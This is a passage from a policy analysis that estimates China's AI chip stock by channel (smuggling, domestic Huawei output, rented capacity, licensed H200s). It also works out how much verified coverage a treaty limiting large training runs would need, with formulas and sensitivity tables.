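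The diversion estimate starts from a list of allegations in indictments and press investigations, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of this. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of servers to China.

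Epoch discounts the allegations for these doubts, then allows for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

smuggled total = known shipments that arrived ÷ detection rate.

Epoch's detection rate is mostly a guess, with a median of 25% and a 90% range of 10% to 80%, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. Epoch based it partly on research into tax evasion, where the authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

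The median estimate is 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The medians imply that known shipments that arrived contained about 130,000 H100e. Given that figure, the total would be 1.3 million if the detection rate were 10% and about 165,000 if it were 80%. Epoch says the available evidence is not enough to determine which rate is closer to the true one.

The resale estimate starts with the number of grey-market vendors inside China. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. Epoch assumes between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the US government had blocked H20 sales and one reseller reportedly sold $400 million of chips. It then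 adds about a fifth for chips that buyers import without a middleman. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from both distributions, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. Averaging narrows the interval, and its lower end, 290,000, is higher than the lower end of either estimate. This narrowing is reasonable if the two estimates have independent errors, but both rely on some of the same press investigations, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

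Two earlier estimates are lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a 90% range of about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk counts these as 140,000 H100e and adds its own estimate of 312,000 for 2025, for a total of 452,000 (range 194,000 to 1.3 million). Most of the gap between this total and Epoch AI's 660,000 comes from 2025. Epoch estimates that smugglers moved 280,000 chips that year, compared with ChinaTalk's 216,000, and that about half of the 280,000 were Blackwells, which count as more than two H100e each.

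The three estimates are less reliable than their agreement suggests, because they are not independent. ChinaTalk starts from the CNAS figure, and Epoch's resale model uses the structure and several of the numbers from CNAS's work. The estimates are also sensitive to single events. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000, after the Supermicro case became public.

Customs data offer a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so importers there have less reason to hide them. At the Supermicro case's price of about $31,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would represent around 100,000 chips passing through Malaysia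 alone. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million in total. The customs gap is more than 200 times as large, which suggests that investigators can document only a small share of the trade shipment by shipment.

Smuggled Blackwells probably have the hardware to send signed reports, but their owners have every reason not to run the software.

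### Capacity rented abroad

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent 1,026,000 H100e abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, and calls this the most uncertain of its figures. It adds up known projects, the largest being a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and applies a multiplier to account for projects it has not found. The big American cloud companies declined to say how much capacity they rent to Chinese customers.

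ChinaTalk's total for China is 2.8 million H100e, while other estimates are below 2 million, because ChinaTalk includes rented capacity. Without it, ChinaTalk's count is 1.8 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers only chips that Chinese companies own. Excluding smuggled chips, it put them at just over 5% of the world's roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, or about 1 million. Epoch's smuggling study implies about 1.2 million without smuggled chips, and adding 660,000 smuggled H100e gives 1.9 million.

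The figures of 1.8 million and 1.9 million are close partly by luck, because two differences between them cancel out. Epoch's figure omits the smaller Chinese chip designers, whose chips ChinaTalk puts at about 200,000 H100e, but it includes about 200,000 more smuggled H100e than ChinaTalk's.

ChinaTalk's second estimate, based on demand, was also 2.8 million H100e. Nick Corvino estimated that Chinese AI services keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. He divided by 55%, because chips serving users are idle part of the time, and added 128,000 H100e for training, which gave 558,000. He then divided by 20%, his estimate of the share of all China's chips that are working at any moment. Using 10% instead would give 5.6 million, and using 30% would give 1.9 million.

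This calculation seems to count idle time twice, since the 558,000 already includes idle chips. Dividing the average number of busy chips, about 271,000 including training, by 20% would give about 1.4 million. The match with the supply-side total is therefore weak evidence that either estimate is right.

Rented chips are the easiest for the US government to locate. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds outside the United States should cover only the location of these chips, and only for some of them. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. The coverage figures below leave out rented capacity, because Chinese companies do not own it and the host country could inspect it or cut it off.

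### The count by channel

| Channel | H100e | 90% range | Date | Does a feature cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports before the H200 | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Through 2025 | No |
| Domestic production, including dies made abroad | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Through 2025 | No |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Through 2025 | No, though Blackwells could report |
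| Huawei's new output | 880,000 | Not given here | Full year 2026 | No |
| Licensed H200s sold to China | 40,000–96,000 | Rough limits, not an interval | August to October 2026 | No, but the sellers have records |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Early 2026 | Location only, for some |

The three channels through 2025 add up to 2.0 million H100e, slightly more than 1.9 million because this table includes the smaller Chinese designers.

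### The H200s that arrived in 2026

The H200 was supposed to change these proportions. Washington has licensed sales to ten Chinese companies, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which carries a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report, adds that Washington had cleared the companies to buy up to 100,000 each. Beijing wanted them to keep the chips outside the mainland to protect demand for Chinese chips.

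On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, and was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

Kress didn't say how many chips were sold, but prices suggest between 40,000 and 96,000. Two of Epoch's smuggling cases involve H100s at about $25,000 each, and at that price $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a Chinese university's purchase notice listing H200 cards at 437,350 yuan, or about $60,000, and at that price the same sum would buy 40,000. The lower number fits better with Reuters' reporting that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. But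 the university price probably includes a middleman's markup, so Nvidia may have sold more than 40,000.

Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue, because at $25,000 each the chips would cost $15 billion. Earlier sales can't explain much of the difference, since *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) dates the first shipments to this summer. The chips may have come through buyers in other countries, or the figure may be wrong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Hong Kong lacks the power to run the licensed chips that companies must keep there.

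Before the deliveries began, Grunewald forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, or roughly 740,000 H100e. He expected about 60% of this to be legal H200s and 25% to be Ascends made in China, with smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad providing the rest. That implies around 440,000 H200s, at least four times as many as Nvidia's revenue suggests. It also implies only about 185,000 H100e of Ascends made in China, whereas Epoch later estimated Huawei's whole output at 880,000 H100e.

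The forecast assumed that a shortage of HBM would limit Huawei. Huawei got around part of the shortage by designing a chip without HBM, and used its stockpile for many of its other chips. The total was well within Grunewald's range, but the mix of chips, which determines coverage, was almost the reverse of what he expected.

### Coverage now and under larger sales

Current coverage is close to zero, since even the licensed H200s do not have to report anything. The table below therefore shows what coverage would be if every H200 sold to China were verified. The middle column uses the 1.9 million H100e that China owned at the end of 2025 as the unverified stock. The right-hand column adds Huawei's estimated output for 2026 to that stock.

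| H200s in China, all verified | Coverage with the end-2025 stock | Coverage with Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (deliveries by August) | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 40,000 (low estimate of sales by late October) | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| 96,000 (high estimate) | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| 600,000 (the reported Hong Kong stock) | 24% | 18% |
| 750,000 (ten firms taking 75,000 each) | 28% | 21% |
| 1,000,000 (ten firms taking 100,000 each) | 34% | 26% |

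Even if ten companies each bought 100,000 chips and let Washington verify all of them, about three-quarters of China's compute would remain unverified. The right-hand column probably still overstates the verified share, because it leaves out chips smuggled in 2026 and new output from Huawei's Chinese competitors. Domestic production alone would also reduce coverage every year. To keep coverage at 21%, China would have to import about 230,000 verified H100e for every 880,000 that Huawei made.

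### How errors in the total affect coverage

The number of verified chips should be the more reliable part of the coverage figure. Each one has a serial number and a buyer, and responds when checked. Some will have failed or be sitting in a warehouse, but the verifying state has a list of these chips and can investigate them one at a time. No such list exists for the rest of the stock, and the people who know most about the smuggled chips are trying to hide them.

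With 750,000 verified H200s and the end-2025 stock, coverage would be 33% if smugglers had brought in 290,000 H100e, the bottom of Epoch's interval, and 21% if they had brought in 1.6 million. Uncertainty about smuggling alone therefore changes coverage by 12 percentage points. Coverage would be 38% if legal imports, domestic production and smuggling were all at the low ends of their ranges, and 19% if they were all at the high ends. That spread is wider than a 90% interval, because the estimates are unlikely to all be so wrong in the same direction.

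When coverage is very low, the same errors barely change it in absolute terms. With 20,000 verified chips, coverage is 1.3% at the low end of the smuggling range and 0.7% at the high end, both too low to be reassuring.

Timing adds further error to these counts. Epoch AI records a chip when its seller books the revenue, which may be months before the chip is running in a data centre. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burned out. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, so a year-old estimate can be badly out of date.

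Epoch AI's newest data indicate that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in China. The data come from its chip-imports database, which uses customs records and estimates of domestic production and is summarised in *Geopolitics of AI*. Ten per cent of the 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025 is 2 million, which agrees well with the count above. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100e in 2026. If China's share were still 10% at the end of the year, its stock would be over 4 million H100e, and Huawei's output plus the known H200s would leave more than a million unexplained. China's share is most likely falling, but the count would look the same if China had a large uncounted source of chips.

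For a claim that a rival has no hidden compute, the error in number of chips matters more than the percentage error. Epoch's 90% interval for smuggled compute is 1.3 million H100 equivalents wide, enough for 26 clusters the size of the defence ministry's.

The verifying state could compare these estimates with a declaration from Beijing. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which reportedly puts the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. A petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP, so if the official figure uses 16-bit precision, it comes to about 1.6 million H100e, 300,000 less than the estimate of 1.9 million. The difference could come from smuggled chips that officials left out, a different definition of AI compute, or an error in the outside estimates. The verifying state would need much better data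 to find out which.

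## Checking whether sensitive work runs on unverified chips

Suppose ten Chinese companies each bought 100,000 H200s and Washington could check how every chip was used. Verified chips would then make up about a quarter of China's compute, but Washington's chance of detecting military projects would depend on where China ran them. If China assigned projects to chips without regard to verification, each project would have about a 25% chance of running on verified chips. With ten independent projects, Washington's chance of seeing at least one would be 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. If China kept all such work off verified chips, the chance would be zero, even if those chips made up 90% of its compute.

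China could end up running its sensitive work on unverified chips on purpose or by accident. A defence laboratory may use Huawei chips because its government forbids it to use Nvidia's, or because it tried to buy Nvidia's and failed. A laboratory that had tried and failed would probably switch once foreign chips became plentiful. The best evidence of a deliberate policy would be a written rule and records of sensitive users turning down foreign chips they could have had. China has hardly any verified chips yet, so the existing evidence is about foreign chips in general, which are the most likely to carry verification features later.

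### Rules that keep sensitive users off foreign chips

In January 2026, Bloomberg's *China to approve Nvidia H200 chip purchases as soon as 1Q* described a plan to let Chinese companies buy H200s for selected commercial uses. Its unnamed sources said that, for security reasons, Beijing would bar the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises from using the chip, though any of them could apply for an exception. Beijing had already put similar limits on Apple devices and on products from the American memory-chip maker Micron.

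A government can want to keep foreign chips away from sensitive work without having anything to hide from inspectors. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, according to *Acceleration or Autonomy*, Wang and Delach's review of Chinese commentary on the H200. State media warned that foreign chips might allow surveillance, tracking or remote shutdown. Nvidia denied any wrongdoing. But a chip that reports its location to the seller's government does allow tracking, so adding verification features would give Beijing a better reason to keep the chip away from sensitive work.

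In November 2025, Reuters reported an earlier rule that requires new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. According to the version of the report in Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), regulators told projects less than 30% complete to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and said they would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Most Chinese data centres have received some state funding, so the rule could affect far more than military and government computing, though Reuters' sources did not know whether it applied nationwide. The rule seems at least partly intended to support Chinese chipmakers, since it guarantees customers for Huawei and its Chinese competitors.

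Beijing wants to keep most licensed H200s outside the mainland, which would also keep them physically away from military sites there, although a user on the mainland could still rent them remotely. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, adds that China's main planning agency must approve each purchase.

The US government is also trying to keep Chinese military work off the licensed chips. Its licences for the H200 require safeguards to stop blacklisted organisations and military users from reaching the chips remotely, according to the Reuters investigation *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026). *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Nvidia had not yet accepted the customer checks that Washington wanted for a sale to ByteDance. Keeping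 military work off these chips makes sense for export control, but it also means that the chips Washington has the best chance of verifying are among the least likely to run military work.

The formal separation has gaps. Bloomberg points out that private companies such as Alibaba and Baidu sell computing services to many state firms and government agencies, and that nobody outside the Chinese government knows what it will count as critical infrastructure. A few days after Bloomberg's report, officials reportedly told some companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) gives university research labs as an example, and some Chinese universities do a great deal of military research.

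### What procurement records prove

Chinese military units and universities publish many of their procurement notices, some of which request Nvidia chips by name. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), written for WireScreen, a platform for data on Chinese companies, analysed more than 3,800 procurement records. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and military academies requested specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025. Nearly half of these requests were for the A100 and A800, from the generation before the H100.

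Costello told The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. This is too strong, because the same article explains that the records end with suppliers agreeing to deliver. Different kinds of document support different conclusions:

| Document | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
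|---|---|---|
| Tender | A particular buyer wanted a particular chip | Whether anyone supplied it |
| Contract award | A supplier agreed to provide it at a stated price | Whether it arrived, and where it came from |
| Rental contract | The buyer agreed to pay for time on such chips | Where the chips are and who owns them |
| Research paper naming the chip | The researchers report using it for that work | How many chips they have, and what else they run on them |

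An award is still good evidence that a delivery probably followed. Baptista notes that public buyers in China must by law confirm that a supplier can fulfil the order before they announce a winner. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* relays a Reuters finding that four universities had bought servers with restricted Nvidia chips, including the Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites and got a machine with eight A100s. Tenders are weaker evidence. Two more universities asked for similar servers, but Reuters could not tell whether they got them.

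The number of requests is also a poor guide to the number of chips. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which does research for the PLA's cyber force, had bids fail after the export controls began and had to relist them in another form, so a count of requests could include the same need twice. It could also miss a lot, since the most secret projects are unlikely to advertise for suppliers.

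Baptista's investigation has the most recent detailed evidence. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the US export blacklist since 2001, bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan, or about $123,000. Its management school made the purchase, which shows that a defence-linked university can get H200s but is weak evidence that the chips are used for weapons research. The purchase may not have broken Beijing's reported rule, because a university isn't clearly part of the military or a state-owned enterprise.

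The university's rental contracts matter more for verification, because location checks would not reveal that a military-linked group was using chips in someone else's data centre. In January 2026, the university's cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each, to fine-tune AI models and train them by reinforcement learning. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, roughly what the university later paid for a single H200, so such a group can easily afford to rent.

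These rented H200s were almost certainly unverified. Nvidia's first licensed shipments to China came in the summer, months after the contracts began, so the servers must have contained smuggled chips or been outside China. In December 2025, NDTV's *How China Is Already Using Nvidia's Powerful H200 AI Chips* carried a Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers that found H200s were reaching Chinese buyers through the grey market. The two chips from October could have come from either source, since the records contain little about their origin.

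The procurement evidence shows that China's military researchers don't avoid foreign chips, but it doesn't show that they use verified ones. Smuggled H100s and old A100s are foreign but unverified, so a laboratory that uses them is as hidden from the verifying state as one that uses Huawei chips. A cautious verifier would assume that almost all Chinese military computing falls outside any agreement based on licensed chips.

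### Small purchases and civilian models

The quantities in these documents are tiny. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. It thinks the true figure is higher, because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that buyers often hide chips inside large orders for many products. Even a hundred times as many would be only 5,600 chips.

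Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, used this point to dismiss the WireScreen findings. He told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, and that China has enough domestic chips for all its military uses "with millions to spare". Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and "millions" is generous, since Huawei has made only a few million Ascends. But he is right that nobody could train a frontier model on the chips in these records.

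Much of the military work described in PLA procurement records does not need a frontier training run. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of these records, which they analysed at Georgetown University. In May 2025, one PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using language models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Sixteen H100s would take about 1,500 years to complete a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but they were enough for the laboratory because DeepSeek and Alibaba had already trained the models.

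Other units requested one DeepSeek system to translate documents and analyse flight paths and another to command groups of unmanned vehicles. McFaul and Bresnick note that companies trained many of these models, including DeepSeek's, on American-designed chips. A civilian company could therefore train a model on fully verified H200s, describe the job truthfully and publish the model, and the PLA could then run it on any hardware. Use verification would correctly identify the job as commercial training, but the military could still benefit from the verified chips without having access to them.

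### Evidence that the military uses Chinese chips

The evidence for deliberate separation comes from the same kind of records. Many of the tenders that McFaul and Bresnick read require domestic technology. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes a private company that builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors and has defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan. Sunny Cheung, a Jamestown analyst, concluded from several hundred tenders that the PLA increased its use of such contractors in 2025. Reuters, in a story carried by BusinessWorld, said it could not confirm this trend, though its own search of tenders and patents found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips.

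A tender for "domestic" hardware may actually be for American chips. Costello found that American chips were often disguised in records as part of "domestic" servers. A later Jamestown study, as summarised by Live in the Future, found universities asking for "domestic chips" with 141 GB of memory in late 2025. No Chinese chip in production had that much, but the H200 has exactly 141 GB. Buyers apparently knew they were supposed to ask for domestic chips, which suggests that the preference for Chinese chips is a real policy and that people get around it.

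Limited supply also explains some of the pattern. Costello told The New York Times that the export controls slowed military buyers and made them accept lower specifications, and that the buyers took about a year to adapt. The records don't distinguish a buyer that chose Huawei for security from one that settled for it after a failed bid for Nvidia chips.

A better test may come if H200s become easy to buy legally in China. If the military then stopped asking for Nvidia chips, policy would be the likely explanation. The evidence so far is mixed. In June 2026, five months after the reported ban, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs* counted at least seven universities with military ties that were seeking H200s. But universities are a special case, and there is much less recent evidence about the PLA's own units.

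### Which chips trained China's leading models

Beijing's policy favours the opposite arrangement for frontier training. Feng (2026) reports in *Game-changer* that the government planned to let selected companies buy limited numbers of H200s if they explained why a Chinese chip wouldn't do. Analysts saw the plan as a way to ease a bottleneck in frontier training while Chinese chipmakers catch up. If the H200s had use verification, the verifying state might therefore see a good part of China's commercial frontier training but none of its military work.

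It is hard to establish who trained which model on which chips, partly because training has several stages. In pre-training, the stage that needs a large cluster, a model learns from trillions of tokens (words or word fragments). Post-training then improves the model with examples and feedback. Much of post-training is generating and scoring answers, which has hardware needs closer to those of inference.

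DeepSeek said it had optimised V4, released as a preview in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that Ascends had done some of the training. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) point out that Huawei did not specify the training stage in its own statement. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that this fleet could handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training, but find no proof that V4's pre-training ran on Huawei hardware. They think DeepSeek and its competitor Moonshot still keep their Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

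Some of those Nvidia chips may have been smuggled. The Decoder mentions press allegations that DeepSeek smuggled them on a massive scale. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, made a different accusation. He wrote to the commerce secretary that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek improve models that the Chinese military later used, according to Domino Theory. His letter is about technical help, so even if true, it would not show that DeepSeek had smuggled chips.

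Indictments are stronger evidence, since prosecutors must be ready to prove them in court, but they mostly concern shipments. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors trace $510 million of servers to China, which does not show which models anyone trained on them. A company's own admission can be more useful. In April 2026, *China AI Firm Discloses $92 Million of Banned Nvidia Chip Servers* (Lin and Hawkins, 2026) reported that a Chinese AI company had disclosed servers with banned chips to Beijing. At the Supermicro case's price of about $31,000 a chip, $92 million would buy about 3,000 chips, which is substantial for one company but too few for the largest training runs.

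The evidence for training on Chinese chips comes mainly from the companies. McFaul and Bresnick write that Zhipu, another leading developer, is "reportedly" using Huawei chips for training. Meituan, a food-delivery company, has given much more detail, saying it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips, the size of the defence ministry's cluster in the opening example.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham checked whether this was plausible. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens. The standard estimate for training compute is six FLOP per active parameter per token:

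6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80 GB H800, which rules out Huawei's newer models and suggests the Ascend 910B or something similar. On such chips the run would take about 33 days. Meituan hasn't published the actual duration or efficiency, but its account is consistent. LongCat shows that a Chinese company can complete a large run without foreign chips, but because it performs below the leading models, it doesn't show that a company can match them that way.

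### What separation costs

The buyer state pays for separation in speed, and the price depends heavily on the task. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham compared Huawei's Ascends with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell-generation chip. Their figures are modelled estimates:

| Task | Ascends needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Holding a model in memory and moving its data | About 2 |
| Running a finished model | 3–5 |
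| Frontier training | 8–10 |

Training is the worst case because the chips work in step, so one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others. The gap in raw arithmetic is only about five to one. If the comparison with older Nvidia chips is similar, a count in H100e overstates Ascends' training performance by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Huawei's estimated 2026 output of 880,000 H100e would then do the training work of about 440,000 to 550,000 H100s.

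Software is another obstacle. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to Huawei's equivalent takes time and skilled engineers. Meituan had to divide its training work across the cluster in six different ways and design parts of the model around its chips' small memory. Chips from different makers are also hard to combine in one training run because their software, networks and number formats differ. A state's largest possible hidden training run may therefore be much smaller than its total uncovered compute suggests, though the leftover chips can still run experiments and finished models.

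Electricity is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Huawei's newest design, the Ascend 950DT, uses about as much energy per output token as a GB300. The older 910C uses about three times as much as the 950DT.

Using Ascends instead of Nvidia chips would be a small burden for most of the military work in the procurement records. A laboratory that needs sixteen Nvidia chips to adapt an existing model could use 50 to 150 Ascends instead, which a defence ministry can afford. The laboratory's engineers would probably have more trouble with the software than with the extra hardware.

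Frontier training takes far more compute, but remains possible. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Western commentators have called a frontier-class model, took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train. They assumed the same 35 trillion tokens as LongCat, because Moonshot has not published its token count. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete this pre-training in about 49 days (range 33 to 146), while 50,000 GB300s would take about five days. Experiments and failed attempts may use four or more times as much compute as the final run, so the whole project would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascends for much of a year.

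The disadvantage of using weaker chips comes closer to preventing a training run as the run gets larger. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is about 12 times the size of K3's. To finish it in 90 days, a developer would need about 340,000 Ascend 950DTs, even if a cluster that large lost no more time to failures than a small one. That is almost half of the Ascends with high-bandwidth memory that Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make in 2026, and many of those are models other than the 950DT. The run would take nearly three years on 50,000 chips like Meituan's, compared with 180 days on the 50,000 H100e in the opening example.

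These disadvantages explain why Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips for their most important runs. That preference is a poor guide to what they would do under an agreement, because today they lose nothing by training on chips that Washington might one day be able to monitor. If an agreement banned K3-sized runs and verified every H200, a developer willing to break it could move the final run to 50,000 Ascends and wait about seven weeks.

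## Calculating the coverage a claim needs

An absence claim depends on the absolute amount of uncovered compute. China could use 50,000 unverified Ascends to break a ban on training runs the size of Kimi K3's, whether they made up half of its chips or 1% of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this point about proposals to monitor only newly made chips. Even if the existing chips became a small part of the total, "there is still a large absolute number of them". MIRI is a research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people.

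A verifying state can still express its requirement as a percentage, but the percentage depends on the threshold, the size of the buyer state's stock, and assumptions about how the buyer state would cheat.

### From a threshold to a percentage

The first step is to work out how many chips a violation would take, which depends on four quantities:

- T, the threshold in FLOP, which is a political choice
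- p, the number of operations one chip can perform per second at its peak
- u, the utilisation, or the fraction of that peak the chip sustains
- t, the response time, or how long a hidden run could continue before the verifying state found and stopped it

One chip performs p × u × t operations in the time available, so the number of chips a violation needs is

N = T ÷ (p × u × t).

The second step compares N with the unverified chips. If the buyer state owns S chips and coverage is c, then (1 − c) × S of them are unverified. The buyer state may not be able to move all of these to a secret project, so let a be the share it can divert. The violation is out of reach if a × (1 − c) × S is less than N, which gives

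required coverage = 1 − N ÷ (a × S),

or zero if the result is negative.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar test for a single data centre, called compute accounting. The owner has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The formula applies the same test to a whole country.

For a claim about training, only chips with use verification count towards coverage.

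### Thresholds near today's largest training runs

The largest training run of known size was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Newer runs are probably larger, but developers publish little about them, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5. This is one forum author's estimate, but it is in line with Epoch AI's finding that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

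The table below takes p as 10^15, the peak speed of an H100 at 16-bit precision. It sets u at 0.35, slightly below the 40% in earlier examples, and t at 90 days. S is the 1.9 million H100e that China owned at the end of 2025, and a is 1, meaning China could divert every unverified chip. The results here and in the rest of the section illustrate the formula and are not published estimates.

| Threshold (FLOP) | For comparison | Chips needed (H100e) | Required coverage |
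|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Grok 3 passed this in February 2025 | 37,000 | 98% |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 | 184,000 | 90% |
| 10^27 | Twice Grok 4 | 367,000 | 81% |
| 5 × 10^27 | Ten times Grok 4 | 1.84 million | 3% |

The required coverage falls from 98% to 3% as the threshold rises fiftyfold. The threshold in the last row requires almost no verification because a run that size would take nearly every chip in China. The threshold in the first row, 10^26 FLOP, requires nearly complete coverage, and training a model with that much compute is no longer unusual. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

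If China's stock doubled to 3.8 million chips, the required coverage for a threshold of 5 × 10^26 would rise from 90% to 95%, because the verifying state could still tolerate only 184,000 unverified chips.

China's smuggled chips alone are enough to exceed most of these limits. At the median estimate of 660,000 H100e, they could perform about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, more than three times Grok 4's total and more than the forum estimate for the largest models of 2026. Even at the low end of Epoch AI's interval, 290,000 H100e, they could perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. These totals assume that one project could use all the chips, but smugglers have sold them to many buyers.

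To meet the coverage requirement for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the number of unverified chips must fall below 184,000, and selling China more verified chips doesn't reduce that number. If China imported another 100 million chips and the United States could check the use of every one, coverage would reach 98%, but the larger stock would raise the required coverage to 99.8%. China would still have the 1.9 million unverified chips it started with.

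Verification of chip use also has to be very accurate. If it left 5% of each verified chip's time unexplained, the unexplained time across 1.8 million verified chips would equal the work of about 90,000 chips, and the required coverage would rise from 90% to 95%. If it left 10% unexplained, even 100% coverage would fail, because the unexplained time across all 1.9 million chips would equal the work of 190,000.

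### Varying the assumptions

The next table keeps the threshold at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the stock at 1.9 million, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chips needed (H100e) | Required coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 184,000 | 90% |
| Response takes 180 days | 92,000 | 95% |
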